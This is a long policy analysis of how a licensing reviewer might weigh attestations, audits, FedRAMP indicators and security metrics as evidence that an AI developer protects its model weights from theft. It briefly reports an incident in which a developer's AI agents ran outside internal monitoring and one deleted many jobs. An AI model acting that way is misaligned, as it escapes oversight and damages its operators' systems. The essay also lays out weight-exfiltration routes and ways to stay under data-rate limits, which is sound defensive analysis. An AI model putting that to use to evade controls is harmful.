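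If C is nine times R, the bar is 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. Developer A starts at 2 to 3, so all its evidence together needs a ratio of at least 13.5. To show that it would stop a leading state, it would need a ratio of 81. Three independent results like the pass on the middling test would have a combined ratio of 64, which is more than enough for the first claim. Their combined ratio would be much lower for the second claim, because many companies that can't stop a state would also pass.

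C is smaller than the damage from a theft, because a badly protected company may never suffer one. If a theft would do 36 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and a weak developer had a one in four chance of a theft (assumed figures again), C would be nine times R. The size of C and R is a political question, and member states that expect to benefit from the model will probably disagree about it with those that expect to be harmed.

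Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the costs. A reviewer who fears a theft might make that mistake by setting C very high and then also lowering P to be safe, when the fear should affect only C.

The rule is for a reviewer who has to decide now. If P is just under the bar, asking for one more document or requiring a repair may be better than refusing. Medical practice also gives reason to be modest about the rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors haven't used the model widely. Its thresholds often seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors used.

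### Whether anyone can put numbers on security

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed 90 attempts between 1981 and 2008 to measure or model security with numbers. Verendel found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of the methods were valid, since hardly anyone had compared them with data from real systems. Many had borrowed assumptions from other fields, such as economics and reliability engineering, without good evidence that they held for security. Verendel concluded that nobody had shown that these methods worked, but did not conclude that measuring security is impossible.

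Shostack replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* that the question was too broad. Nobody can reduce health to one correct number, but doctors still measure many useful things about it. Shostack also thought that a measurement could be useful without being correct. Cormac, a commenter on the post, predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion.

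Cormac Herley raised a deeper objection in an abstract that Schneier (2016) quoted in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. He argued that an observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. The odds rule can accommodate this because it doesn't require proof. A confirmed theft by a petty criminal would immediately reduce the probability of SL3 to near zero, while good results can only raise it gradually. Herley also argued that no observation can refute the claim that a particular safeguard is necessary, so lists of required safeguards tend only to grow. A licensing body that wrote such a list into its conditions would have the same problem.

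Since then, researchers have collected more data on real organisations, but this hasn't settled the matter. Woods and Böhme's 2021 survey of cyber risk research, *SoK*, showed how simple statistics can produce spurious results. Banks, for example, buy good security and still suffer many attacks, because more criminals want to rob them. Woods and Böhme concluded that the evidence available then could not show which security measures reduce harm.

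The 2024 review was more optimistic, partly because it added industry studies based on insurance claims. In one, by the insurance broker Marsh, companies that hardened their systems (for example, by switching off services they didn't need) were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure for multi-factor login was only 1.44, the lowest of the eleven measures Marsh tested. Yet a Microsoft study had found that multi-factor login cut the risk to individual accounts by 99 per cent. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests uneven roll-out as one explanation, and concludes that how a company implements a measure matters more than whether it has one.

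Such figures roughly cap the likelihood ratio. *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* (Recamara) describes a later Marsh study in which companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. If such incidents are rare, learning that a company rehearses can multiply the odds that it will avoid one by at most about 1.15. Even if this carried over to theft of weights, it would raise the reviewer's estimate for Developer A only from 40 per cent to 43 per cent. It may not carry over, because few of the insured companies can have held anything as valuable to a thief as a frontier model.

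Sceptics still have a good case against precise numbers. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) still cites Verendel for the view that the validity of quantitative methods is largely unclear, and doesn't try to validate any. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) agrees with an earlier diagnosis that the field has enough techniques but isn't clear about what would count as evidence. Even the security levels depend on judgement, and most of the experts RAND consulted commented on only a minority of the attacks.

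The method is still useful with rough inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough, because the main benefit comes from asking whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to get, but thought trying to produce them improved the safety argument. Producing numbers also takes time, and *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites earlier findings that the extra effort discourages practitioners.

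A review panel can sometimes reach a decision using ranges. Suppose its members' guesses for Developer A's starting probability run from 25 to 55 per cent, and they put the combined ratio of its evidence anywhere from 3 to 6. The result lies between 50 and 88 per cent. Every member should vote against approval for now, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If they put the ratio between 5 and 20 instead, the result could be anything from 63 to 96 per cent, and the panel would have to find out more. It might start by asking Developer A how many penetration tests it had commissioned, a number that would reveal almost nothing to a thief.

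## Summary attestations and certificates

The signed attestation is probably the document in Developer A's file that would help a thief least, because it need only contain a conclusion. A developer can write such a statement itself, or pay an accounting firm to test its controls and sign a report (the best-known kind is the SOC 2 report). It can also get a certificate from a body that audits companies against a standard, usually the international standard ISO 27001. None of the three shows the reader the security design. They differ in who examined the controls and who decided what to examine.

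### Anthropic's ten controls

The AI company Anthropic has published several versions of a statement about its own weight security. In May 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced a tier of safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that it had added more than 100 controls, described a selection of them, and counted 5.2 per cent of its employees in security and "security-adjacent" roles. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) has only ten notable controls, with a sentence or two on each. A second *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it lists the same ten, which cover most stages of a theft:

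- To keep intruders out, Anthropic requires hardware keys for logging in, runs only approved software on employees' devices, and lets only approved devices log in to systems with weights.
- To stop them moving around, it separates its networks, makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.
- To protect the weights themselves, it requires a second employee to approve access.
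- To stop copies leaving, it limits the rate of outgoing data and blocks storage of weights outside approved cloud locations.
- Throughout, it collects logs centrally and looks for anomalies.

This list is some evidence of competence, because a company that had never thought about weight theft would be unlikely to produce it. But it contains no figures, so a reader can't tell how low the limit on outgoing data is or how many employees can approve access. In May 2025 Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected them, over time, to make it very difficult to copy out the weights undetected.

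The exclusions are more informative. In February Anthropic put two groups out of scope: state attackers with abilities such as chaining new exploits for unknown flaws, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines the second group by access, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The term therefore covers an angry engineer of ordinary skill who works on those systems, as well as a trained spy. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, so an ASL-3 statement could be entirely true and still not support a claim to SL3.

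Anthropic's reason for the exclusion has also changed. In 2025 it excluded state programmes that specifically target it, because it expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. By February 2026 its reason was that stopping such attackers needed more investment in security than it had made. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. These admissions are stronger evidence than the list of controls, because a company that could keep out a state's best hackers would have little reason to deny it.

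### What six hidden caveats cost the reader

In the August version, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and, according to the same commentary, didn't identify which six. In February it had marked only one redaction in the list, in the entry on approval by a second employee, citing "public safety considerations".

The six controls with caveats could be any of 210 combinations from the ten. If the reader has no idea which six they are, each control has a 60 per cent chance of carrying a caveat. Three of the ten bear most directly on copying the weights: the second approval, the limit on outgoing data and the storage restriction. The chance that all three are free of caveats is 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or 1 in 30.

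A caveat could be trivial, such as one small office that hasn't received its hardware keys yet, or serious, such as a whole research cluster that is exempt from the limit on outgoing data. A serious caveat is plausible, since in May 2025 Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It makes sense for Anthropic not to say which controls have caveats, because that would show a thief where to start. But readers then have to discount all ten controls. Anthropic could have told readers more at little risk, for example by stating how many of the six caveats affect more than 5% of the systems that hold weights.

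Anthropic published some caveats about a related safeguard, its monitoring of how its own AI models behave inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the monitoring's coverage, which ranges from every item in one category of traffic to 0.02 per cent of another. In one incident, an employee's AI agents worked outside the monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how the company found out. The statement "We monitor internal use of our models" would have been true throughout, despite these gaps.

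Anthropic has let some outsiders read text it withholds from the public, which helps address the suspicion that a company is citing security to hide embarrassing information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the August report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

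A developer's statement can also be wrong without anyone lying. In 2025 Anthropic listed its filters against biological weapons as consistent across environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations with its models ran without those filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic's February 2026 report, published during this gap, still listed the filters among its protections. The company later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Filters are separate from weight security, but Anthropic made its claims about both in the same documents and on the same authority.

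### A SOC 2 audit, step by step

An outside auditor might have caught such a mistake. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it held a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, which many software companies also hold.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. The company being audited first chooses and pays the accounting firm and defines the boundary of the "system" that the firm will examine. Of the AICPA's five categories of criteria, only security is compulsory, and the company decides whether to add others, such as confidentiality or privacy. Managers then describe the system and its controls and sign an assertion that the controls meet the criteria. Most customers want to know whether their own data is safe, so an AI developer might well include its chat service and leave out the research cluster where new weights accumulate. An accurate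 report on that system would contain almost nothing relevant to weight theft.

The audit comes in two types. In a Type 1 audit, the firm judges whether the controls exist and are suitably designed on one day. In a Type 2 audit, it also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year. Type 2 is much better evidence, but a developer applying for a licence may not be able to supply it for the systems that matter. If Developer A plans to train its model on a new cluster, the controls there have no history to test.

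For Type 2, auditors interview staff, inspect records, and repeat some of the checks themselves. They can't examine every event, so they take samples. Suppose Developer A made 500 copies of its existing models' weights last year, each needing two approvals, and the auditor checks 25 of them. If ten copies lacked the second approval, the auditor has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one did, the chance is 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at finding frequent lapses than a single unapproved copy, which is all a thief needs. Worse, the auditor picks the 25 from a list that the company's approval system produced, so a copy made by going around that system wouldn't be on it.

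When the auditor finds a failure, they record it in the report as an exception, usually with a reply from the managers. The auditor gives a qualified opinion only if the failures mean that the controls, taken together, don't meet one of the criteria. A report with a clean opinion can therefore still contain a page of exceptions, which careful readers check first.

A company can also exclude subcontractors from the audit and list the controls it assumes they have, which auditors call the carve-out method. Most AI developers keep weights in data centres that other companies run, so the carve-out can remove the guards, the locks and much of the hardware from the audit. A reviewer would need the cloud provider's own report to assess many of the physical routes to the weights, and the two reports might still leave gaps between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's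 concern that its computing power is growing across providers of uneven security maturity.

### SOC 3 and ISO 27001

A full SOC 2 report describes the controls and gives the results of each test, so companies normally show it only to customers and partners who agree to keep it confidential. It is partly design evidence and would be useful to a thief. The SOC 3 report, the public version, comes from the same kind of examination. It includes the auditor's opinion, the managers' assertion and an outline of the system's boundary, but omits the detailed controls, the tests and the results.

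The SOC 3 report also omits the exceptions, so a reader who has only that report can't distinguish a company with no failures from one whose failures the auditor considered tolerable. If the only exception concerned the approval of weight copies, the SOC 3 report would leave out the most important sentence in the SOC 2 report.

ISO 27001 covers whether a company has an orderly system for managing its security risks. The company defines the scope, assesses its risks, and decides which to reduce and which to accept. It also writes a document justifying why it included or left out each of the 93 controls on a reference list. A certification body reviews the paperwork, then checks whether the company follows it. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in between, and is often a single page with a name, a scope and some dates.

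A company could conclude that a crime syndicate might steal its weights, decide to accept the risk, record the decision properly, and keep its certificate. An auditor might object if the reasoning was careless, but the standard sets no minimum level of protection for model weights. The AICPA's criteria set none either, and neither scheme requires the company to name the attackers it can stop.

| Document | What a clean result supports | What stays open about weight theft |
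|---|---|---|
| Developer's own statement | The developer knows the main routes and claims to have covered them | Whether the controls exist everywhere, and whether they work |
| SOC 2, Type 1 | The controls existed on one day and suited the criteria | Whether staff follow them |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | The controls mostly worked in the samples tested | Rare failures, excluded systems and skilled attackers |
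| SOC 3 | An auditor reached a clean opinion on some system | All of that, plus which controls and which exceptions |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company manages security risks in an organised way | Which risks it decided to accept |

### Seals, certificates and breaches

The best-known evidence that certificates can mislead comes from online shopping and privacy seals. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that displayed a seal with those that didn't. He identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the largest issuer, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without one.

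By the odds rule, a TRUSTe seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 for the claim that a site was trustworthy, so a reader should have trusted the site less after seeing it. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal and TRUSTe gave them one without checking much. A stricter scheme, BBBOnline, didn't show the same pattern. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe after alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

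A SOC 2 audit involves far more checking than a TRUSTe seal did, so 0.45 is not an estimate for SOC 2. A licensing body could also remove much of the selection effect by requiring a report from every developer. But a weak developer would still have reason to look for a lenient auditor, and that would be harder to prevent.

Breaches at certified companies get more attention than they deserve as evidence. The retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards from its tills. MarketWatch reported that a unit of EY, Equifax's auditor, had certified the credit bureau's information security to ISO 27001 before its 2017 breach. Intruders got in through a known flaw that Equifax hadn't fixed and took data on about 147 million people. Both cases show that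 a certificate doesn't guarantee security, but hardly anyone claims it does. To estimate a likelihood ratio, one would also need to know how often similar companies without certificates lose data. That comparison is hard to make for the card standard because nearly every large retailer has to meet it.

The Equifax case shows the kind of failure that can get past an audit. The company had a procedure for fixing known flaws and a tool for inspecting network traffic, so an attestation that it had both would have been true. But the procedure missed a server, and the tool wasn't working because one of its digital certificates had expired.

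More recent allegations concern whether the audits happen at all. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of faking evidence and drafting auditors' conclusions for hundreds of customers. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issue the reports. Customers who relied on the reports could not tell from reading them who was right. A licensing body would at least want to approve the audit firms itself.

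### Does the threat of punishment make statements reliable?

A defender of attestations would reply that signing a false one is risky. In the United States, accounting firms that do SOC 2 work must let other firms review their audits every three years, and an accountant can lose their licence over a bad enough audit. Prosecutors and former employees can also take the companies themselves to court. In September 2025 the Georgia Institute of Technology agreed to pay $875,000, without admitting liability, to settle a case started by two former members of its security team. The US government alleged that the university had given the Defense Department a cybersecurity score of 98 out of 110 for a "fictitious" environment that didn't match any system covered by its contracts.

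The reply works well for statements that are specific and deliberately false. Georgia Tech's score was a number about a named thing, and somebody could check it. The reply works less well for statements like Anthropic's remark that it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and another standard, because it is hard to imagine what evidence would disprove that. It doesn't help at all with honest mistakes like the missing filters.

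Courts are also less predictable than the argument implies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, partly over a security statement on its website that the SEC considered false. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claim about that statement proceed. The SEC then dropped the case in November 2025. Even a successful case comes years after the signature, long after any stolen weights are gone. The threat of punishment gives a reviewer a reason to insist on statements precise enough that a court could find them false, but it can't replace checking whether they are true.

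### What the law requires developers to state

Two sets of rules now oblige some developers to make statements about weight security, and both let them leave things out in public.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must define a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. They send the EU's AI Office documents describing these measures, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If publication is needed to deal with serious risks, the companies publish only a summary, and they can remove anything that would undermine their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

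California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. Developers can redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

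The European rule is better suited to a reviewer, because an official can read material the public can't and the attackers to be defended against are named. But it also gives the AI Office an archive that a thief would want. California's rule creates less of a target, but outside readers have to rely on the developer's word. Neither rule requires anything like a clean SOC 2 report on the systems that hold the weights, so both mostly produce developers' statements about themselves.

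### Developer A's clean report

Suppose that Developer A's attestation is a clean SOC 3 report, and that 95 per cent of companies that meet SL3 could get one, as could 75 per cent of those that don't (both figures assumed). The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 75, or 1.27, which raises the reviewer's probability that Developer A meets SL3 from 40 to 46 per cent. Approval requires a combined ratio of 13.5, which would take about eleven independent reports of this quality.

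For the claim that Developer A would stop a leading state, the assumed pass rates are 95 and 90 per cent. Their ratio is 1.06, which raises the probability of the claim from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The mix of companies assumed earlier implies a higher ratio, about 1.16, but that raises the probability to only 11 per cent.

An auditor's refusal to give a clean opinion would be far more informative. On the same assumed figures, 5 per cent of good developers and 25 per cent of weak ones fail to get a clean opinion, so a refusal would cut the probability of SL3 from 40 to 12 per cent. That is a good reason to require the report from every applicant and to ask whether any other auditor has refused one a clean opinion in the past few years.

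The reviewer can also learn more from the same audit if the auditor signs a different statement. The AICPA's rules allow a SOC 2 report to cover extra criteria, so the licensing body could write its own. It could require a boundary that includes every system holding weights, with no carve-out for cloud providers, and a count of the exceptions that affected access to weights. The auditor would test all of this, and the reviewer would receive a page of answers that names no machine, person or setting. If 90 per cent of good developers and 40 per cent of weak ones could get a clean result on those terms (again, assumed figures), the ratio would be 2.25 and the probability would rise to 60 per cent. The auditor would still be checking whether the controls operate as described, and controls that do so won't stop a gang that has found a way around them.

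## Measurements of how well security controls work

An auditor can confirm that a control operates, but a reviewer also wants to know how many systems it covers and how fast it works. Developer A tries to show this with a page of six metrics. The figures in the last column are assumed.

| Metric | How to compute it | Developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Account coverage | Accounts that need a hardware key ÷ all accounts | 98% |
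| Machine coverage | Machines running monitoring software ÷ all machines | 99% |
| Time to patch | Days from the release of a fix to its installation, averaged over serious flaws | 6 days |
| Time to detect | Hours from an intruder's first action to the first alarm that staff act on, averaged over intrusions | 9 hours |
| Two-person approval | Accesses to weights with two valid approvals ÷ all accesses | 100% |
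| Copying time | Size of the weights ÷ the most data that could leave unnoticed in a day | 200 days |

AI developers publish very few measurements of how well their security controls work. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to track how quickly it closed exceptions to its controls and to shorten the time between a risk appearing and someone dealing with it. Almost the only measurement it published was the share of its staff working in security.

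### What drops out of the count

A machine coverage figure is only as accurate as the list of machines it is based on. If engineers set up a server and never register it, it is left out of both the count of monitored machines and the total, so coverage can reach 100 per cent while that server has no monitoring. A reviewer should ask how the company finds its machines, and whether it checks the list against network scans and its cloud bills.

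Time to patch has a similar problem. Suppose staff install a serious fix on nine of ten servers after five days and forget the tenth. If the company counts only finished installations, its average stays at five days however long the tenth server goes unpatched. If it also counts the open case, the average after 200 days is 24.5 days. An attacker needs only the tenth server, so the age of the oldest open case is more useful to a reviewer than either average. The server that Equifax's procedure missed in 2017 would probably have been left out of its averages too.

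Investigators can calculate the time to detect only for intrusions that somebody noticed, and they have to work out afterwards when the intruder arrived. A company that catches clumsy intruders in nine hours but never notices skilled ones will report a time of nine hours. Test attacks give a more reliable figure because the testers know when the attack started.

The rate of two-person approval depends on what counts as an access. Anthropic's rule, for example, applies to employees, who must also justify each request and are given only temporary access. But servers also load the weights automatically whenever they start up, without anyone approving each load. Developer A's 100 per cent covers only requests from people, and approving those does not stop a thief who takes over one of those servers. It would also help to know how many requests the approvers refused, because if they refused none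 of last year's 500, they may not have been reading them.

### Two terabytes at ten gigabytes a day

The time needed to copy out a secret is a useful measure only for a company whose secrets are very large. Anthropic limits outgoing data because frontier weights, unlike a list of passwords, are too large to fit in an email. To set these limits, the company had to learn how data was flowing out, which also helped it detect intruders. It thinks it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

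The calculation is

copying time = W / r

where W is the size of the weights and r is the most data that could leave each day without anyone noticing. Developer A's weights take up two terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. Assume that up to 10 gigabytes a day could leave the servers that hold them, taken together, without setting off an alarm. Copying then takes 200 days. The thief would be sending about 0.9 megabits a second, less than most video streams use.

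A long copying time is useful because it gives the other defences more chances to catch an attacker who is stealing the model weights. If they had a 1 per cent chance of catching him each day, he would have about a 60 per cent chance of going undetected for 50 days and a 13 per cent chance of going undetected for 200.

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief wants the weights at full size, that the limit applies to all the servers combined, and that he has to use the network. The table shows what happens if any of these assumptions is wrong. It also assumes a speed for the drive.

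| Situation | Time to copy |
|---|---|
| As Developer A calculates it | 200 days |
| The thief shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size | 50 days |
| The limit applies to each server, and he uses ten | 20 days |
| Both of these | 5 days |
| He plugs in a portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second | 33 minutes |

Engineers often shrink a model's weights by rounding each one from 16 bits to 4 so that the model costs less to run, usually with some loss of quality. The company may even have made such a copy for its own use, so W should be the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

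A limit on outgoing data can't cover all normal traffic. If Developer A's existing model sends customers 500 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, its servers already send out two terabytes of text daily, as much as the whole set of weights. The company has to exempt that text from a 10-gigabyte limit, so an intruder who controls the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in what look like answers. The company may also move weights between data centres, which means sending terabytes at once. A reviewer should ask for a list of the kinds of traffic the limit exempts.

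The metric can also reveal more than the developer intended. A thief who guesses that the weights take up two terabytes can divide by 200 days to find the limit of 10 gigabytes a day, and then stay under it. Developer A would do better to report "more than 90 days", because the thief could then work out only that the limit is below about 22 gigabytes a day.

### Whether good numbers mean fewer breaches

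Companies collect security metrics because they believe better numbers mean fewer break-ins. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested a version of this belief using only measurements an outsider can make. They computed 258 features of each organisation's network. Five were signs of careless management, such as mail servers that forward anybody's messages. Nearly all the rest described spam, phishing and scanning from the network over the previous two months. They took more than 1,000 incidents from three public collections, trained a program on the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones.

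At one setting, the program flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that went on to have a known incident and 10 per cent of the others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 for a future incident. That is impressive for a method that needs no help from the organisation. The method also exposes almost nothing about the organisation's security, because an attacker can make the same measurements.

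Most flags are still false alarms, because victims made up far less than 1 per cent of the organisations in the data. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000, 100 out of 100,000 organisations will be victims, and the program will flag 90 of them. It will also flag 9,990 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged organisations will have an incident. For an organisation without a flag, the risk falls to about 1 in 9,000. Liu and colleagues point out that a program that called every organisation safe would be more than 99 per cent accurate but useless.

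How long bad traffic lasted and how often it came back mattered about twice as much to their forecast as its volume did. They think this may be because an organisation's habits change more slowly than the threats it faces. This is a reason for a reviewer to ask how quickly a company fixes its flaws, as well as how many it has today.

However, the study has little to do with weight theft. Liu and colleagues left out physical attacks and deliberate misuse by employees, so it can't help with the half of Developer A's claim that concerns disloyal staff. Most of the incidents were attacks on websites, and only 16 of the roughly 700 in the largest collection were classed as espionage. Liu and colleagues also warn that organisations keep many incidents quiet, so some of their "non-victims" were probably victims. They suggest that insurers and corporate buyers could use such forecasts, and two of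 the seven authors were affiliated with a company, QuadMetrics.

Insurance data, such as that in the Marsh studies, is useful because analysts can compare what a company said about its controls with what it later lost. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance and advising clients on risk, so it benefits when companies believe that insurers know which controls work. Its figures may well be right, but companies applying for cover have a reason to overstate their controls. They also claim only for losses they have noticed and can put a price on. If someone secretly copied a developer's weights, the developer might never make a claim.

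The misleading pattern Woods and Böhme described in banks could also appear among AI developers, where the developer with the best metrics might have suffered the most attacks.

Nobody can yet check directly whether results from ordinary companies apply to frontier developers, because there are too few developers and too few known thefts for a statistical test. The case for applying them is that skilled criminals also use easy routes when they find them. Patching quickly makes a break-in like the one at LastPass less likely. Liu and colleagues also regard their forecast as closer to the chance that an organisation falls victim once someone has targeted it, and frontier developers should assume they are targets.

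A website vandal who meets a well-maintained network goes elsewhere, but a syndicate that values the weights at $200 million has reason to keep looking for a way in. Good metrics are therefore only weak evidence that a company meets SL3, although bad metrics are strong evidence that it doesn't. Good metrics are even weaker evidence of security against a leading state, which can use unpublished flaws for which no fix exists, so even a company that installs every fix within six days has no protection against them.

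### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is trying to replace long descriptions of security controls with continuous measurements of results. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Under its older process, Rev5, a company writes a security plan that often runs to 800 pages or more, and outside assessors check it every year. In March 2025 the government announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x. According to *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, cloud companies will produce security metrics automatically and continuously so that reviewers can automate their work too.

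FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) sets out more than 40 short statements of the results a company should achieve. They cover limits on inbound and outbound network traffic, automatic inventories, central logs that intruders can't tamper with, and login methods that resist phishing. Companies choose how to demonstrate each result. Under an earlier version, written for the pilots, they had to list the systems covered, the automated checks and how often they ran. That list gives much less information than a full design, and a program can read it.

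Most of the indicators contain no numbers, though. Companies must "persistently" review whether their machines limit outgoing traffic, but each company chooses its own limit. Two companies could both satisfy that indicator even if one allowed a thousand times as much data to leave as the other. A licensing body that copied the scheme would have to add minimum values.

According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the first 20x pilot attracted 26 submissions in 2025, and FedRAMP reviewed 13 of them in the time available. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (June 2026) announced that 20x was "no longer just a pilot", that three classes of certification would open in August, and that new Rev5 applications would end in June 2027. Class A, the lightest, has seven indicators. FedRAMP estimates that Class C certification, for services that a whole agency might use, takes six to twelve months and costs about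 $200,000. It celebrated the first full Class C certification on 2 November. Class D, the most demanding, is still in development and should open by August 2027.

Even a Class D certificate could have the same gap as a SOC 2 report on a chat service, because it would cover only what agencies use. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, has been on FedRAMP's list of priority AI services since September 2025.

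In the second pilot, which received 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when companies defined what would count as a failure and when the assessor had read the code behind the automated checks. It also found that assessors were unsure how deeply and widely to test. Both findings are relevant to weight security. If nobody reads the code, the checks could all pass while testing the wrong thing, but anyone who reads it also sees part of the security design.

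Critics doubt that anyone is checking closely enough. Former employees told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that FedRAMP was now little more than a rubber stamp, and FedRAMP admits to working with "an absolute minimum of support staff". Coalfire has asked whether agency officials would be safer with a package checked by an outside assessor than with a vendor's "self-attested, automated control check". The question is fair, though Coalfire has an interest in the answer because companies pay it to do such assessments.

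The older process also had serious problems. In 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft for detailed diagrams of the encryption in one of its government cloud services, and ProPublica reports that FedRAMP was not satisfied with what it received. ProPublica found breakdowns at every stage of that review, which Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist, called "security theater".

Metrics are also useless if nobody reviews them. GAO found that four agencies fully monitored only three of the eight cloud systems it examined, and that they didn't always review the monitoring results cloud companies sent them. A licensing body that received daily figures from ten developers could easily leave some unreviewed too.

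### How 99 per cent can leave out the weights

Suppose Developer A has 10,000 machines, 100 of which form the cluster that will hold the new weights, and monitoring software runs on 9,900. Coverage is 99 per cent whether the 100 unmonitored machines are old laptops in a cupboard or the entire cluster. The cluster could be unmonitored without anyone having cheated, since engineers may keep extra software off training machines for fear of slowing down or crashing an expensive run.

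Once a licence depends on a number, people will also try to improve the number in ways that don't make theft harder, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A manager who has a week to patch every serious flaw can relabel one as moderate. He can delete a forgotten server from the inventory without switching it off, or rush through overdue updates just before the quarterly count.

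The easiest remedy is for the reviewer to write the definitions. Developer A would then have to report coverage separately for machines that store, load or can reach the weights, and give the figure for its worst cluster instead of an average. In the example, the worst cluster's figure would be zero. The reviewer can publish the definitions because they don't describe any particular site. Developer A's answers do add some risk, because an attacker who saw the zero would know there was a serious gap, although he would still have to find it.

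A reviewer can also compare the figures with raw records. To test the claim about two-person approval, the reviewer might pick 50 entries at random from the storage servers' own log of who read the weights, and ask to see both approvals for each one. If 5 per cent of all accesses had no second approval, the reviewer would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such access. But these records name the approvers, which makes them easier to target. To reduce that risk, the reviewer could inspect the records at the company's offices and take away only a count of the missing approvals. Replacing the names with codes is safer still, but then the reviewer can't easily tell whether two codes belong to two different people.

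The developer might also alter the chosen records before handing them over. To rule this out, it can send the reviewer a cryptographic fingerprint of every log entry on the day the entry is made. Each fingerprint is computed from the entry combined with random data, so that nobody can work out the entry from it. If someone later changes the entry, it will no longer match its fingerprint. The fingerprints add almost no exposure, but they can't show that an entry was true when it was made. Measurements signed by the hardware could help with that.

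Asking for the exceptions is the most informative remedy but also the most dangerous, because a list of the hundred unmonitored machines would be nearly as useful to a thief as a list of unfixed flaws. The reviewer can get most of the benefit from counts, such as how many exceptions affect systems with access to the weights and how old the oldest one is. If Developer A replied that there were 100 and that the oldest had been open for 14 months, the reviewer could withhold the licence until the company had closed them, and would not need to know where they were.

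### What Developer A's numbers are worth

If 80 per cent of companies that meet SL3 would have metrics as good as Developer A's, and 50 per cent of those that don't would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. On its own, this raises the probability of SL3 from 40 to 52 per cent. The clean SOC 3 report had raised it to 46 per cent. If the two documents were independent, together they would raise it to 57 per cent, but they probably rely on some of the same logs, so the right figure is likely lower.

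Suppose 55 per cent of companies that could stop a leading state have good metrics, compared with 50 per cent of those that could not. The ratio is 1.1, so good metrics raise the probability that Developer A would stop such a state from 10 to 11 per cent. If companies that could stop a state had good metrics as often as other companies at SL3, a more generous assumption, the mix of companies assumed earlier would give a ratio of 1.33 and a probability of only 13 per cent.

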